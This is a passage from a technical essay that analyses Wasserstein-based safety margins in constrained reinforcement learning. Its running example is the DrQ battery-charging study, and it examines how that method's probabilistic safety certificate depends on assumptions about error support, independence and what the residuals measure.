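# Wasserstein safety margins in reinforcement learning when the assumptions behind their guarantees fail

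## Safety constraints, margins and the Wasserstein distance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the agent must respect, in many applications even while it is still learning. Some methods keep the agent a computed distance, called the safety margin, inside its limit. The size of the margin depends on the errors that the agent's model has made so far. To allow for worse errors, these methods consider every probability distribution close to that of the recorded errors, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. A theorem then bounds the probability that the agent breaks the limit, if certain assumptions hold.

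The running example is a simulated battery from *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (Kandel and Moura, 2020). The lithium-ion cell must charge quickly from 20% to 70% of its capacity while its terminal voltage stays at or below 3.6 volts. Every 2.5 seconds, the agent picks a charging current between 0 and 46 amperes.

### The charging problem as a decision process

The *state* is the description of the present on which the next moment depends. For this battery, it consists of the state of charge and the voltage across a capacitor that represents the slow part of the cell's electrical response. The *action* is the current. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on the earlier past, which makes the problem a Markov decision process. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, here minus the square of the gap between the state of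 charge and its target. The reward is −0.25 for a step that leaves the battery at 20% and −0.01 for one that leaves it at 60%, so the agent receives less reward at each step when it charges slowly.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability to each action. The *value function* of a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from a given state onward if it follows that policy:

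V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s.

Here E is the average over all random outcomes, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

An agent maximising reward alone would choose the largest current. The terminal voltage is the sum of the cell's voltage at rest (which rises with its charge), the capacitor voltage, and the current times an internal resistance of 0.01 ohm. If the first two add up to 3.3 V, a current of 30 A brings the terminal voltage exactly to its limit, and each additional ampere raises it another 0.01 V above that.

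A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process that tracks a running total of cost as well as reward, and sets a limit on the cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of formulating this limit. In one of the most popular, the goal is to find the policy with the highest value among those whose expected total cost stays below a threshold. This formulation is appealing because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the same methods can handle both.

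An average, however, describes safety poorly. Suppose that one charging policy exceeds 3.6 V by 0.01 V in every run, while another stays within the limit in nine runs out of ten and exceeds it by 0.1 V in the tenth. Both have an average excess of 0.01 V, so any constraint on the expected excess either allows both or rules out both. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, object more generally that a limit on expected cost does not control the probability of rare, costly runs.

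The alternative is a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability itself:

P(voltage ≤ 3.6 V) ≥ 1 − η.

The violation limit η is the highest probability of a constraint violation that the designer accepts. Kandel and Moura set it to 0.02. At that value both of the policies above fail, the first because it always exceeds the voltage limit and the second because it does so in 10% of runs. But a chance constraint measures only how often the voltage exceeds its limit, not by how much.

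It also matters whether the probability in the formula refers to a single step or to a whole run. If each of 50 steps carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one violation in the run would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, about 64%. Lu and Yi constrain the whole run, requiring the discounted total cost to stay within its budget with probability at least 1 − η. A whole-run constraint is more useful but harder to compute, because it depends on the distribution of entire trajectories and does not split into a sum of steps. According to Wachi and colleagues, most earlier work on the probability that any step of a run is unsafe therefore uses approximations or extra assumptions. Kandel and Moura write their chance constraint for one state and one action at a time.

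### Why a learner needs a margin

An engineer who knew the cell's resistance and its resting voltage at every level of charge could calculate the largest safe current and use exactly that. The agent doesn't know these values and relies on a model fitted to past steps, whose predictions may be off by 0.05 V. If the model predicts 3.59 V for some current, the true voltage could be 3.64 V, and the agent would break the limit despite predicting that the current was safe.

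There is a further difficulty, which Kandel and Moura put at the centre of their work. An agent that starts with no information about its environment can find out which actions are unsafe only by taking some of them. A margin offers a way around this. Let q be the distance by which the designer moves the limit inward, so that the agent works with a limit of 3.6 − q volts, and let the cost of a step be

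c = 0 if the voltage is at most 3.6 − q, and otherwise c = voltage − 3.6 + q.

With q = 0.05 V, the working limit is 3.55 V. A step that reaches 3.58 V then counts as a 0.03 V violation, although the battery is still 0.02 V below its real limit. The agent thus gets experience of violating the working limit before it violates the real one, as long as the margin is larger than its errors. Control engineers call this constraint tightening, and they shrink the margin as the model improves.

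The agent uses these costs to learn a *constraint value function*, H(s,a), which estimates the total future violation after action a in state s. It then takes only actions for which H is not positive. In the battery study, H is calculated as if the agent takes the safest available actions afterwards, so a positive H means that, by the agent's estimate, even those actions would cross the working limit.

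Because the internal resistance is 0.01 ohm, each 0.01 V of margin reduces the current that the agent may use at a given state by one ampere. The designer therefore wants the smallest margin q that still meets the chance constraint. Let R be the amount by which the true voltage exceeds the prediction. A margin q meets the constraint if R exceeds q with probability at most η. If the designer knew the distribution of R, the smallest such q would be its (1 − η)-quantile.

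### From recorded errors to a set of distributions

In practice, the designer has a list of N past errors, the *residuals*. The *empirical distribution* gives each residual weight 1/N. Suppose there are 100 residuals, of which 98 are 0.01 V or less and two are 0.03 V. Under the empirical distribution, a margin of 0.01 V is exactly enough for η = 0.02, because the two larger errors have a total weight of 2%.

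This calculation gives no weight to an error that has not occurred yet. That is a weakness even if the residuals are independent and identically distributed (*i.i.d.*), meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution and no draw influences another. An error that happens 2% of the time has a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 13%, of being absent from a list of 100. Outside the list, only the *support*, the range of values that a residual can take, restricts future errors. If the prediction can never be off by more than 0.1 V in either direction, the support runs from −0.1 to 0.1 V and its width D is 0.2 V.

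Distributionally robust optimization addresses this problem by replacing the single empirical distribution with a set of candidates, the *ambiguity set*, and requiring a decision to work under the worst of them. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They place it between the older traditions of stochastic programming, which takes one distribution as given, and robust optimization, which drops probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome. In more recent work, the ambiguity set contains all distributions within a chosen distance, the *radius* ε, of the empirical distribution.

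This requires a distance between distributions. The *Wasserstein distance* treats probability as a material that has to be moved, like earth from one heap to another, and it equals the least average distance that the material must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, write it for discrete distributions as a transport problem. Let π(i,j) be the amount of probability that goes from the value xᵢ of the first distribution to the value yⱼ of the second. Then

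W = min Σ π(i,j) · |xᵢ − yⱼ|,

where the minimum runs over all transport plans that empty every xᵢ of exactly its probability and fill every yⱼ with exactly its own. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781 for material that has to go from a mine to several building sites. Leonid Kantorovich relaxed it in the 1940s by allowing one source to split its load among several destinations.

For the battery, take the simplest possible record, 100 residuals that all equal zero. Now move two of them, 2% of the mass, to 0.1 V. The distance between the old distribution and the new one is

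0.02 × 0.1 V = 0.002 V.

The Wasserstein distance is in volts here because it is an average displacement. Moving all of the mass by 0.002 V gives the same average as moving 1% of it by 0.2 V. A small radius therefore rules out frequent large errors but allows rare ones. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) use the same arithmetic in an example in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, where moving a share ε/ρ of the probability by a distance ρ gives an average displacement of ε. If the support is unbounded, ρ can be arbitrarily large.

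The example also shows how an ambiguity set determines the margin. With a radius of 0.002 V and η = 0.02, the worst distribution in the set can place 2% of its mass at 0.1 V, or more than 2% at any smaller positive error. The margin therefore has to be 0.1 V, even though every recorded residual is zero. With a resistance of 0.01 ohm, this margin reduces the charging current by 10 A. The radius controls the size of the set, which Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn want to be rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but small enough to exclude pathological distributions that would make every decision too cautious.

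The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best-known alternative measure, compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same value and ignores how far apart different values are. In its usual form, it is infinite if a candidate distribution puts any weight on a value outside the data, so the ambiguity set contains only reweighted versions of the observed residuals. A Wasserstein ambiguity set can also include distributions with unseen values, and the Wasserstein distance grows in proportion to how far probability must move to reach those values. The reversed Kullback-Leibler divergence also allows unseen values, which is why Lu and Yi choose it for a problem with finitely many states, but around a finite list of residuals it still excludes every continuous distribution.

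### Which errors go on the list

So far the residual has been the difference between a predicted voltage and a measured one, which the agent can compute after every step. But the agent's decisions depend on H, an estimate of everything that will go wrong from now on. The agent cannot measure that total when it makes a decision.

The *value error* is the gap between such an estimate and the true value. Suppose that H is 0.02 V for some state and action, and that the true total of future violations is 0.09 V. Then

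value error = 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07 V.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, describe this quantity as often unmeasurable because the true value cannot be obtained without the underlying decision process and its transition probabilities.

What the agent can compute is the *temporal-difference (TD) error*. A correct value function satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value now equals the cost of this step plus the expected value at the next. The TD error is the amount by which a single observed step departs from this condition. If the agent observes a cost of 0.01 V and its estimate for the next state is 0.04 V, then, without discounting,

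TD error = 0.01 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.03 V.

Both lines subtract the agent's present estimate from the better figure, so a positive number means the agent has underestimated the danger. Fujimoto and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which changes only the sign. The TD error still contains an estimate, the 0.04 V for the next state, which may also be wrong.

Kandel and Moura's algorithm, DrQ, sets its margin from a Wasserstein ambiguity set, using TD errors as the residuals. The theory behind it provides a *certificate*, a proof that under certain premises the probability of violating a limit is at most a stated number. The premises include that the designer knows the support of the errors, that the residuals are i.i.d., and that they measure what the agent gets wrong. Kandel and Moura call the resulting guarantee idealistic and acknowledge that TD errors do not exactly represent the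 model's error. Their battery agent nevertheless learned to charge with few violations, so the method can be useful where the theorem does not strictly apply.

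## The certificate and its premises

DrQ is short for distributionally robust Q-learning. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. These estimates form the Q-function, which in deep Q-learning is a neural network. DrQ also trains a second kind of network, the constraint value function H, and uses the errors of H to set the safety margin.

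### How DrQ sets and uses its margin

Chow, Yu and Pavone (2015) had already separated constraints from rewards in *Two Phase Q-learning for Bidding-based Vehicle Sharing*. They studied how a car-sharing company should choose which customer bids for one-way trips to accept, so as to maximise revenue subject to a minimum average use of its cars. Their algorithm first finds the decisions that can satisfy this constraint, then maximises revenue among them.

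Kandel and Moura adopt this structure, with one H for each constraint. In the usual formulation, H estimates the future cost on the assumption that the agent will go on to take the most rewarding of the permitted actions, so H changes whenever the reward estimates do. The convergence proof of Chow and colleagues apparently works only if the two functions learn at different speeds. Kandel and Moura avoid this condition by assuming that the agent will take the safest actions instead:

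H(s,a) = c + min H(s′,a′).

Here c is the cost of the current step, s′ is the next state, and the minimum is over the actions a′ permitted in that state.

Each training episode is one charging run. The agent has no protection in the first episode. Both networks start from random values, so the agent acts more or less at random and may exceed 3.6 V. At every step it stores the state, the current, the next state, and how far the voltage was above or below 3.6 V. It then fits H and Q to these records, with a starting margin equal to the whole assumed width of the error distribution. This margin is 0.2 V in the battery study, so the working limit is 3.4 V. If the resting and capacitor voltages add up to 3.3 V, the agent may then use up to 10 A instead of 30 A.

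After each fit, the agent computes the TD error of H for each stored step. These errors form the empirical distribution, from which DrQ calculates a new margin q, a single number that applies to every state and action.

The new margin changes the costs of old steps. A stored step that reached 3.58 V has a cost of 0.18 V if q is 0.2 V, but zero if q is 0.01 V. The agent therefore stores voltages rather than costs, and recomputes every cost with the latest margin before it fits H again.

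To choose a current, the agent drops every candidate for which H is positive. With probability 0.2 it explores by picking one of the remaining currents at random. Otherwise it picks the one with the highest Q. If H is positive for every candidate, the agent picks the one with the smallest H. In that case the agent estimates that the constraint fails, so no certificate covers that step.

Kandel and Moura illustrate the whole sequence with an invented problem that has 77 possible actions. In the second episode, the agent picks an action that is safe but too cautious. Many episodes later, the errors have vanished, the margin is zero, and the agent picks the best action the real constraint allows.

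One step in this procedure needs an argument that Kandel and Moura do not spell out. They derive q from a chance constraint on H itself, requiring for every distribution in the ambiguity set that

P( H(s,a) + R ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − η,

where R is the error of H. But the algorithm adds q to the costs, not to H. It could hardly add q to H, because a sum of non-negative costs plus a positive margin can never be zero or less. The substitution is sound if R is the value error. Suppose that H is zero for some current, and that the true total of the costs, computed with the margin, is at most q. The cost of the present step is one part of that total, so it is also at most q. The cost of a step above the working limit is its voltage minus 3.6 V plus q, so the voltage is at most 3.6 V.

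### The finite-sample theorem

The certificate rests on a theorem by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn about the expected cost of a decision. If the cost is 1 when the error exceeds the margin and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of exceeding the margin, and the theorem takes the following form.

Let P be the distribution that produces the residuals, and let B be the ambiguity set around the empirical distribution of N of them. Suppose that

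- B contains P with probability at least β, over all the lists of N residuals that could have come up, and
- the designer chooses q so that Q(R > q) ≤ η for every distribution Q in B.

Then P(R > q) ≤ η with probability at least β.

To prove this, suppose B contains P. Then P(R > q) is no larger than the worst case over B, which the designer has checked is at most η. Since B contains P with probability at least β, the bound P(R > q) ≤ η holds with at least that probability.

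(Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn write β for the probability of failure, so their confidence is 1 − β. Kandel and Moura write β for the confidence, as above.)

The proof allows the designer to use the same residuals both to build the set and to choose q. If P is in the set, the worst case over the set bounds the true probability for every margin at the same time, including one chosen after seeing the data.

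Coverage, the first of the two assumptions, is the difficult one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn obtain it from a result about how far an empirical distribution tends to be from the distribution that was sampled. That result requires independent samples and a distribution in which large errors become rare at an exponential rate. A distribution with bounded support always meets the second requirement. DrQ instead takes its radius from a formula that depends only on N, β and the width D of the support.

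*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) repeats the proof for sets centred on the output of a predictive model instead of on the empirical distribution. The same argument works because it relies only on coverage, meaning that the set contains the true distribution often enough.

The violation limit η is not the whole risk, because the set may fail to contain P. In that case the theorem gives no bound, and the probability of a violation could be as high as 1. For one margin and one new error that is independent of the data,

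P(violation) ≤ η + (1 − β).

DrQ's battery study uses η = 0.02 and β = 0.98, which gives an overall bound of about 0.02 + (1 − 0.98) = 0.04, or 4%. The exact bound is 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 3.96%. In a second study, with a more detailed battery model, Kandel and Moura set η to 0.05 and β to 0.9, so the same approximation gives 15%.

The 4% combines two different 2% risks. If 100 designers each recorded their own residuals and computed their own margin, on average at least 98 would get a margin that errors exceed at most 2% of the time. The theorem sets no limit for the other two. Errors might exceed their margin 50% of the time, and they could not tell from their own data that the margin was too small. If they kept using it, they would face the same excess risk at each step.

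### The worst case as a number

An ambiguity set contains infinitely many distributions, so the designer cannot check a margin against them one at a time. Duan, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Approximate AC-OPF with Wasserstein Metric*, derived a formula that replaces this check with a search over a single number. Their problem was a power grid whose wind farms produce more or less than forecast. For residuals r₁ to r_N and a threshold σ, the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives to an error of size σ or more is

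min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λε + (1/N) · Σ (1 − λ(σ − |rₖ|)⁺)⁺ ],

where x⁺ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise.

The bound describes an adversary who has a transport budget of ε and wants errors to reach σ as often as possible. Each residual carries a probability of 1/N and has to travel the distance σ − |rₖ|. The adversary moves the largest residuals first, because they have the shortest way to go, and stops when the budget runs out. The formula finds the same number by minimizing over upper bounds. If each unit of transport carries a penalty of λ, moving a residual gains 1 minus its total penalty, and the adversary leaves it in place when that penalty exceeds 1. The average gain over all residuals, plus λε, is an upper bound on the probability the adversary can achieve. This upper bound varies with λ, and its lowest value is exact.

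For residuals that are all zero, every term of the sum is the same and the expression becomes

λε + (1 − λσ)⁺.

Suppose first that ε is smaller than σ. As λ rises from zero to 1/σ, the expression falls from 1 to ε/σ. Beyond that point the second term is zero and the first keeps growing, so the minimum is ε/σ. If ε is at least as large as σ, the expression never falls below its starting value of 1. The worst-case probability is therefore

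min(1, ε/σ).

With ε = 0.002 V and σ = 0.1 V this is 2%, which agrees with the earlier example.

The designer uses the formula in reverse, to find the smallest σ for which the worst-case probability is at most η. Unless some of the largest residuals exceed the resulting threshold, the answer has a simple form:

σ = (average size of the largest η share of the residuals) + ε/η.

Two of the 100 residuals in the earlier list are 0.03 V, and we can take the other 98 to be exactly 0.01 V. With a radius of 0.001 V and η = 0.02, the largest 2% average 0.03 V and ε/η is 0.05 V, so the threshold is 0.08 V. Without an ambiguity set, it would be 0.01 V. The agent therefore gives up 8 A of current instead of 1 A. Most of the difference comes from dividing by η, because at η = 0.02 each millivolt of radius adds 50 millivolts of margin.

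The formula uses the size of each residual but not its sign. Duan and colleagues need this because grid voltages have both an upper and a lower limit. DrQ's costs have only an upper limit, so overstating the danger does no harm, yet it widens the margin as much as understating the danger does. The margin is therefore wider than it has to be.

In practice, Duan and colleagues subtract the mean m from the residuals and divide by their standard deviation s. They then find σ in these units and convert it back, which for a single constraint gives a margin of q = sσ + m. DrQ does the same. If all residuals are zero, s is zero and the division is impossible, so the example above had to use volts.

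The choice of units matters most when training succeeds. If the recorded errors are all zero and are measured in volts, the required margin is ε/η, which is positive for any positive radius. Kandel and Moura nevertheless expect q to reach zero once the TD errors have vanished. This can happen if the designer sets the largest possible error at a fixed number of standard deviations. Duan and colleagues use 10. With that limit, if the recorded errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.001 V, the margin cannot exceed 0.01 V, whatever the radius, because the assumed range of future errors shrinks with the recorded errors. Kandel and Moura say they set the number of standard deviations from prior knowledge of the problem. If they adjusted it to keep the range in volts constant, q would remain positive.

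### Six premises

The theorem bounds the probability that an error exceeds q. A designer needs six premises to turn that bound into a statement about a battery's voltage during training.

1. The designer knows the support of the residuals. The radius grows in proportion to its width D, so if D is too small, the set is too small as well and may miss the true distribution more often than β allows.
2. The residuals are i.i.d. Without this, the number of residuals no longer measures how much the designer has learned about their distribution.
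3. The residuals are the error that matters. For DrQ, this is the amount by which H understates the true total of future costs.
4. The error at the moment of action comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones.
5. The confidence β holds whenever the agent uses the margin. The theorem gives β for one list of residuals and one margin, whereas DrQ recomputes q throughout training.
6. The constraint is linear in the error. The calculation produces a range of errors from −q to q, and a linear constraint is always at its worst at one end of a range, so the agent needs to check only that end.

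The first two premises provide coverage. The next two connect the distribution in the theorem to the event that the designer wants to prevent.

DrQ meets the linearity premise because its chance constraint adds R to H. A limit on heat would be harder to handle, because a resistor's heat grows with the square of the current. At 0.01 ohm, a current 1 A higher than intended produces 0.21 W of extra heat at 10 A but 0.81 W at 40 A, so no single margin in watts fits both cases.

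The third premise depends on what the agent can observe. Kandel and Moura (2020), in *Safe Zero-Shot Model-Based Learning and Control*, apply the same margin calculation to a controller that predicts the battery's next few voltages and has no value function. There, a residual is the observed value of the constraint minus the predicted one:

R = g(true system) − g(learned model).

Apart from measurement noise, this is the error that could push the voltage over its limit. Errors can build up over a longer prediction, so the controller keeps a separate list of residuals for each number of steps ahead. DrQ has no such observation for H and uses TD errors instead. The predictive controller has other requirements, including a safe path to the goal and one action that the designer already knows is safe. In the battery test, the designer knows that currents up to 25 A are safe at the first step.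 DrQ does not use such knowledge, and its first episode is unprotected.

In the same paper, Kandel and Moura write that the guarantee needs no assumptions about the true distribution. This is correct for the distribution's shape, since the margin holds for every distribution in the ambiguity set, whether or not it is normal or of any other named type. But the designer still has to make assumptions about how the residuals came about and how large they can be in order to show that the true distribution is in the set.

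### Invalid certificates and unsafe policies

The premises are sufficient but not necessary for violations to be rare. If one of them is false, the designer no longer has a proof, but violations may still be rare.

Suppose that a designer records 100 residuals on a warm battery, all of them zero. With a radius of 0.001 V and η = 0.02, the calculation in volts gives a margin of 0.05 V. The agent then charges a cold battery, so the fourth premise is false. Consider two ways in which the cold battery might behave:

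| Errors on the cold battery | Distance from the recorded residuals | Share of errors above the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Every prediction is 0.01 V too low | 0.010 V | 0% |
| One prediction in ten is 0.08 V too low, the rest are exact | 0.008 V | 10% |

Both distributions are far outside the ambiguity set, so the certificate is invalid in both cases. In the first case the agent is perfectly safe, but in the second it may break the limit five times as often as the designer allowed, even though the second distribution is closer to the recorded data. Once the true distribution is outside the set, its distance from the data doesn't show whether the margin is adequate, so the designer needs other evidence.

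Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also note that the bound in their own theorem may hold even when the ambiguity set misses the true distribution. They add that the radius from their theory is larger than necessary, so the set misses the true distribution much less often than the stated probability of failure. Guo therefore treats coverage of the distribution and coverage of the certificate for a particular task as separate standards. For a single margin, a designer needs only P(R > q) ≤ η, a much weaker requirement than knowing the whole distribution to within ε.

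In simulations by Duan and colleagues, the outcome was good even though a premise was false. They modelled a grid with 118 nodes and 18 wind farms, and allowed each constraint a violation probability of 5%. They drew the forecast errors from a Laplace distribution, which is unbounded, but their method assumed that every error lay within ten standard deviations of the mean. The assumed support was only slightly wrong, because a Laplace variable falls outside that range less than once in a million draws. They also estimated the constant in their radius from the data, because the version with a proof was too conservative to be useful.

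Over ten million simulated cases, the constraints held more often than the required 95%, with a reliability of 99.99997% when the method had 100 recorded errors and 97.6% when it had a million. A rival method that assumed normally distributed errors reached only 93.6%. These results support the margin calculation when errors are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which Duan and colleagues ensured by generating the errors themselves. With few records, however, the method was far more cautious than required. With 100 records, violations were more than 100,000 times rarer than the 5% allowed. When Duan and colleagues doubled the capacity of the wind farms, the margins from 100 or 1,000 records were so wide that no way of running the grid satisfied them.

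Kandel and Moura are inconsistent about how much they claim. In the abstract they describe the guarantees as "idealistic", but in the conclusion they write that the guarantees "allow us to guarantee safety throughout the entire online learning process". The abstract is more accurate. The claim in the conclusion would require all six premises to hold for as long as the agent learns, and even then it would not be true of the first episode, because they say the guarantees begin only after the first update of H.

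## Known support

The certificate's first premise is that the designer knows the range of possible errors. This range determines the radius of the ambiguity set, which must be large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with probability β. Kandel and Moura take their radius from a 2018 paper by Chaoyue Zhao and Yongpei Guan:

ε = D · √( 2 ln(1/(1 − β)) / N ).

Here D is the width of the support, N is the number of residuals, and ln is the natural logarithm. With D = 0.2 V, β = 0.98 and 100 residuals, the radius is 0.056 V, far more than the 0.001 V and 0.002 V in the earlier examples. The radius is inversely proportional to the square root of N, so the agent would need about 78,000 residuals to reduce it to 0.002 V.

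### Checking the formula for a single error

Chen and Paschalidis give the same formula, which they credit to a 2015 version of Zhao and Guan's work, but only for errors with finitely many possible values. A voltage error can take any value in a range, so their result does not cover it. However, a short argument shows that when the error is a single number, the formula gives a large enough radius for every distribution on an interval of width D.

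In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance equals the area between two curves. One curve gives the true probability that an error is at most x, and the other gives the share of recorded residuals that are at most x. This share is an average of N independent yes-or-no outcomes, so its standard deviation is at most 1/(2√N). The expected gap between the curves is no larger than that at any x, and over an interval of width D the expected area is therefore at most

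D / (2√N).

In an unlucky sample, the distance is larger than expected. McDiarmid's inequality, a general result about functions of independent samples, limits how much larger. Changing one residual moves a share 1/N of the probability by at most D, so it changes the Wasserstein distance by at most D/N. It follows that, with probability at least β, the distance exceeds its expected value by no more than

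D · √( ln(1/(1 − β)) / (2N) ).

At β = 0.98, the two terms are about 0.5D/√N and 1.4D/√N, which add up to 1.9D/√N. DrQ's formula gives 2.8D/√N, so its radius is almost 50% larger than it needs to be. The formula is safe for any confidence above about 39% if the residuals are i.i.d. and D is correct.

### Several errors at once

Some designers want a single ambiguity set to cover several errors jointly. For example, Kandel and Moura's predictive controller looks up to eight steps ahead, so its prediction errors form a vector of up to eight numbers. In higher dimensions, the samples are spread more thinly, so the empirical distribution approaches the true one more slowly.

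Fournier and Guillin (2015) worked out how fast the radius shrinks as the number of samples N grows. Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2021) apply their result to bounded errors in *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems*. The radius shrinks like N^(−1/2) in one dimension, but only like N^(−1/m) in m dimensions when m is at least 3. Halving the radius therefore takes four times as many samples in one dimension and 256 times as many in eight.

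A direct calculation proves that DrQ's formula fails in eight dimensions, which this rate does not do because it is only an upper limit on the distance. Suppose that the eight errors are independent, that each is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width D, and that the distance between two vectors is the largest difference in any component. A cube centered on a sample and extending 0.18 D in every direction covers at most 0.36⁸ of the possible errors, about 0.028%, so the cubes around 500 samples together cover at most 14%.

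The remaining 86% of the probability is more than 0.18 D away from every sample. The Wasserstein distance is therefore at least

0.86 × 0.18 D = 0.155 D.

The formula gives a radius of 0.125 D for 500 samples at β = 0.98. The ambiguity set misses the true distribution for every possible sample, so its coverage is zero instead of 98%. The result would be almost the same if the errors came from a very fine grid of points, so restricting the formula to errors that take finitely many values does not make it valid.

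Real prediction errors at successive steps tend to rise and fall together, which makes the problem milder than in this example. DrQ avoids the problem because each constraint has its own H, list of residuals and margin. Kandel and Moura separate the constraints to save computation, since treating them jointly would need a number of networks that grows like 2^m. The separation also keeps the radius formula valid, although the constraints' separate failure probabilities add up.

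In *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026) deliberately use the same idea to plan paths for robots. They build an ambiguity set for the robot's position alone, instead of its full state, if the obstacles restrict only position. They build separate sets for limits on speed or control, and divide the total allowed probability of failure among all the sets.

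### How much the assumed width decides

To see how much work D does, take the most favourable record possible, in which every residual is zero. The worst-case calculation then gives a margin of ε/η. The margin never has to exceed the largest possible error, which DrQ's starting value for q takes to be D, so

q = min(D, ε/η).

Residuals other than zero can only make the margin larger. It therefore stays at D until ε drops below ηD, which requires

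N > 2 ln(1/(1 − β)) / η².

D cancels out of this condition, so assuming a smaller D gives a smaller margin but doesn't change how many residuals are needed before the data begin to reduce it. Kandel and Moura do not make this calculation. The condition requires about 19,560 residuals with the settings of their main battery study (β = 0.98, η = 0.02) and about 1,840 with those of their second study (β = 0.9, η = 0.05).

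| Residuals, all zero | Margin at β = 0.98, η = 0.02 | Margin at β = 0.9, η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 100% of D | 100% of D |
| 3,500 | 100% of D | 73% of D |
| 8,750 | 100% of D | 46% of D |
| 100,000 | 44% of D | 14% of D |
| 1,000,000 | 14% of D | 4% of D |

In the main study, an episode without any charging has a total reward of −35, at −0.25 per step. An episode therefore apparently lasts 140 steps, and 25 episodes produce 3,500 residuals. By this calculation, the margin would still be the full 0.2 V at the end of training. A designer who knows that no error can exceed 0.2 V can adopt that margin without recording any residuals, so the ambiguity set adds nothing to the assumption about D until the agent has 19,560 of them.

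In the second study, which has 350 steps per episode, the margin would begin to shrink in the sixth episode and would still be 46% of D after the 25th.

These figures may be too optimistic, because Kandel and Moura call D the diameter of the support in their text but its radius in their tables. If 0.2 V is the radius, errors run from −0.2 to 0.2 V, so the true width is 0.4 V and ε should be twice as large. If 0.2 V is the full width of a symmetric range, the largest possible error is only 0.1 V, and ε/η has to fall below that before the data make any difference. Either way, the agent needs four times as many residuals, about 78,240 in the main study and 7,370 in the second. The second study would end with a margin equal to 92% of the largest possible error.

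The same calculation works in standard deviations, which DrQ uses, instead of volts. If the designer sets the largest possible error at ten standard deviations, as Duan and colleagues did, the margin is the mean residual plus ten standard deviations until the agent has collected at least 19,560 residuals. Setting the limit in standard deviations allows the margin in volts to fall during training, but the designer's assumption about the largest error still determines the margin.

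Kandel and Moura do not report how q changed over time or how many standard deviations they allowed, but they describe the learned policy as high-performing, which suggests that q fell well below 0.2 V or that H did not enforce the working limit accurately. At a resting voltage of 3.3 V and a working limit of 3.4 V, the agent could sustain only 5 A after a minute or two of constant current, because the capacitor branch of the circuit then adds another 0.01 ohm of resistance. The cell's capacity is 8,280 ampere-seconds, so in a 350-second episode this current would raise the charge from 20% to about 41%, far short of the 70% target.

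### A bound that is too small

Suppose the designer assumes D = 0.2 V, but the error is actually 0.3 V in 3% of steps and zero in the rest. The margin cannot go above 0.2 V however much data the designer collects, so 3% of errors exceed it instead of the permitted 2%.

The designer may not notice the mistake for some time. A sample of 20 residuals has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of including none of the large errors, and a sample of 100 still has a 5% chance.

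A single residual of 0.3 V proves that D is too small. But DrQ never compares the residuals with D, and it searches for the margin only among values up to the assumed maximum. If more than 2% of the residuals exceed that maximum, no permitted margin satisfies the chance constraint. Kandel and Moura do not say what the agent should do in that case. If the agent used the largest permitted margin, it would stay at 0.2 V no matter how many large errors it had recorded.

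The radius is not to blame for this failure. Moving 3% of the probability from zero to 0.3 V gives a Wasserstein distance of

0.03 × 0.3 V = 0.009 V,

and with 20 residuals the radius is 0.125 V. The true distribution is therefore close enough to the data to belong to the ambiguity set. It is left out only because the set admits no distribution with errors outside the assumed support.

If the designer dropped the support and kept the radius, the set would include the true distribution, but with 20 residuals the margin would be 0.125 / 0.02 = 6.25 V, more than the cell's entire voltage. With so few data, the method gives a usable margin only because it assumes large errors are impossible.

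A designer could try to avoid the problem by choosing a large D, and the battery's circuit gives an idea of how large it would have to be. At the maximum current of 46 A, the two resistances eventually add 0.92 V to the resting voltage. From a resting voltage of 3.3 V, the terminal voltage therefore reaches 4.22 V, which is 0.62 V above the limit. If H is zero in such a state, it is wrong by at least 0.62 V, and by more if the violation continues over later steps. An untrained network's errors can therefore exceed 0.2 V, which is a correct limit only if the network is already fairly accurate.

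With D = 0.62 V, the working limit would start at 2.98 V, below the cell's resting voltage, so even zero current would count as a violation. If the margin stayed at D, as it does in the calculation in volts, this would continue until the agent had at least 19,560 residuals. The designer therefore has a strong reason to assume a small D, and the data may take a long time to show that the assumption is wrong.

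In some problems, the support can be calculated from other knowledge. Boskos et al. and Gracia et al. study systems with known, linear equations of motion. They assume that the initial state and the random disturbances lie within known ranges, and use these ranges to calculate the range of every later state. Gracia et al. consider such knowledge realistic for robots. DrQ starts without a model of the battery, and its residuals are errors of a neural network that changes throughout training, so the designer has no comparable way to calculate D.

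### Light tails instead of a bound

One reply to these difficulties is that the theory does not strictly need a bounded support. Fournier and Guillin's result also covers unbounded errors, as long as large ones are rare enough. In the version that Chen and Paschalidis present, the average

A = E[ exp(|R|ᵃ) ]

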